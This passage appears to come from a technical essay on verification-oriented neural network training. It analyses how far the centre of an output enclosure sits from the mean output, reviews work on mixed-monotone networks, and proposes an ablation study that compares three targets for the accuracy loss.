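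Training can also remove bias completely by making neurons stable. For a first-layer neuron with independent uniform inputs and a pre-activation centred on 0.5, the bias is at most 0.0625 at radius 1 and 0.004 at radius 0.6. At radius 0.5 the neuron is stable and has no bias. Once every neuron is stable, the network is affine on the input set. The centre of the enclosure, the mean output and the output at the centre of the input set are then equal, so the accuracy loss is the same whichever one it uses.

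The bias cannot change the predicted class of a verified image either, because the centre and the mean both lie in the enclosure, where every point gives the correct class the highest score. This argument applies to about 96% of MNIST images but almost none in TinyImageNet.

A smaller enclosure does not always have a smaller bias. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) build a network as the difference of two nondecreasing functions and bound its output by evaluating both functions at opposite corners of the input box. In their example, the function 1 - |x - 1| on [0, 2] has the enclosure [-2, 2] with one choice of functions and [-1, 1] with another. Both enclosures have centre 0, while the mean for a uniform x is 0.5. The bias is the same because the centre in this method is always the average of the network's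 outputs at the two corners.

Fingerhut and colleagues use a training loss that penalises the width of the enclosure but applies the accuracy loss to the ordinary output at x. On a model of connected water tanks, a small penalty reduced the enclosure from 1.88 to 1.00 times the sampled output range, while the accuracy score (R²) fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. Training can therefore produce small enclosures and accurate outputs without using the centre, at least for this architecture and for regression tasks. They did not test whether using the centre would have worked better or worse.

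### The missing ablation

Koller and colleagues ran ablations, which change one part of a method to see what it contributes, on the loss weight, the input set and the type of enclosure. Wendl and colleagues ran them on the loss weights, attacks, verification tools and underlying learning algorithm. All these experiments apply the accuracy loss to the centre, so they cannot show whether the results depend on the centre being close to the mean.

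Changing the slope would not settle the question, because it also changes the enclosure, even when both slopes give equally tall bands. For a neuron with bounds [-1, 3], slopes 2/3 and 1 both have an error half-height of 0.5. With a uniform pre-activation, their centre biases are 0.042 and 0.375, but their hulls also have different widths, 3.67 and 5.

A cleaner test would keep the chord slope, the input set and the size penalty fixed, and change only the number that enters the accuracy loss. Three versions would be enough:

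- the centre of the enclosure, as now
- the output at the centre of the input set
- the average output for a few dozen random inputs from the set.

For controllers, the environment should also execute the action that matches each version. The results should include every seed, not just the best three, and the centre bias should be recorded during training as a fraction of the enclosure's width. The differences are most likely to appear early in training and on hard datasets, where many neurons are unstable.

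If the sampled average gives more accurate and equally verifiable networks than the centre, the bias is harmful and worth correcting. If all three versions perform equally well, the centre is useful mainly because it saves an extra pass through the network. If the centre beats both alternatives, its advantage probably comes from its dependence on the width of the bounds, which makes the accuracy loss act as a second size penalty, and a more accurate estimate of the mean would remove that advantage.
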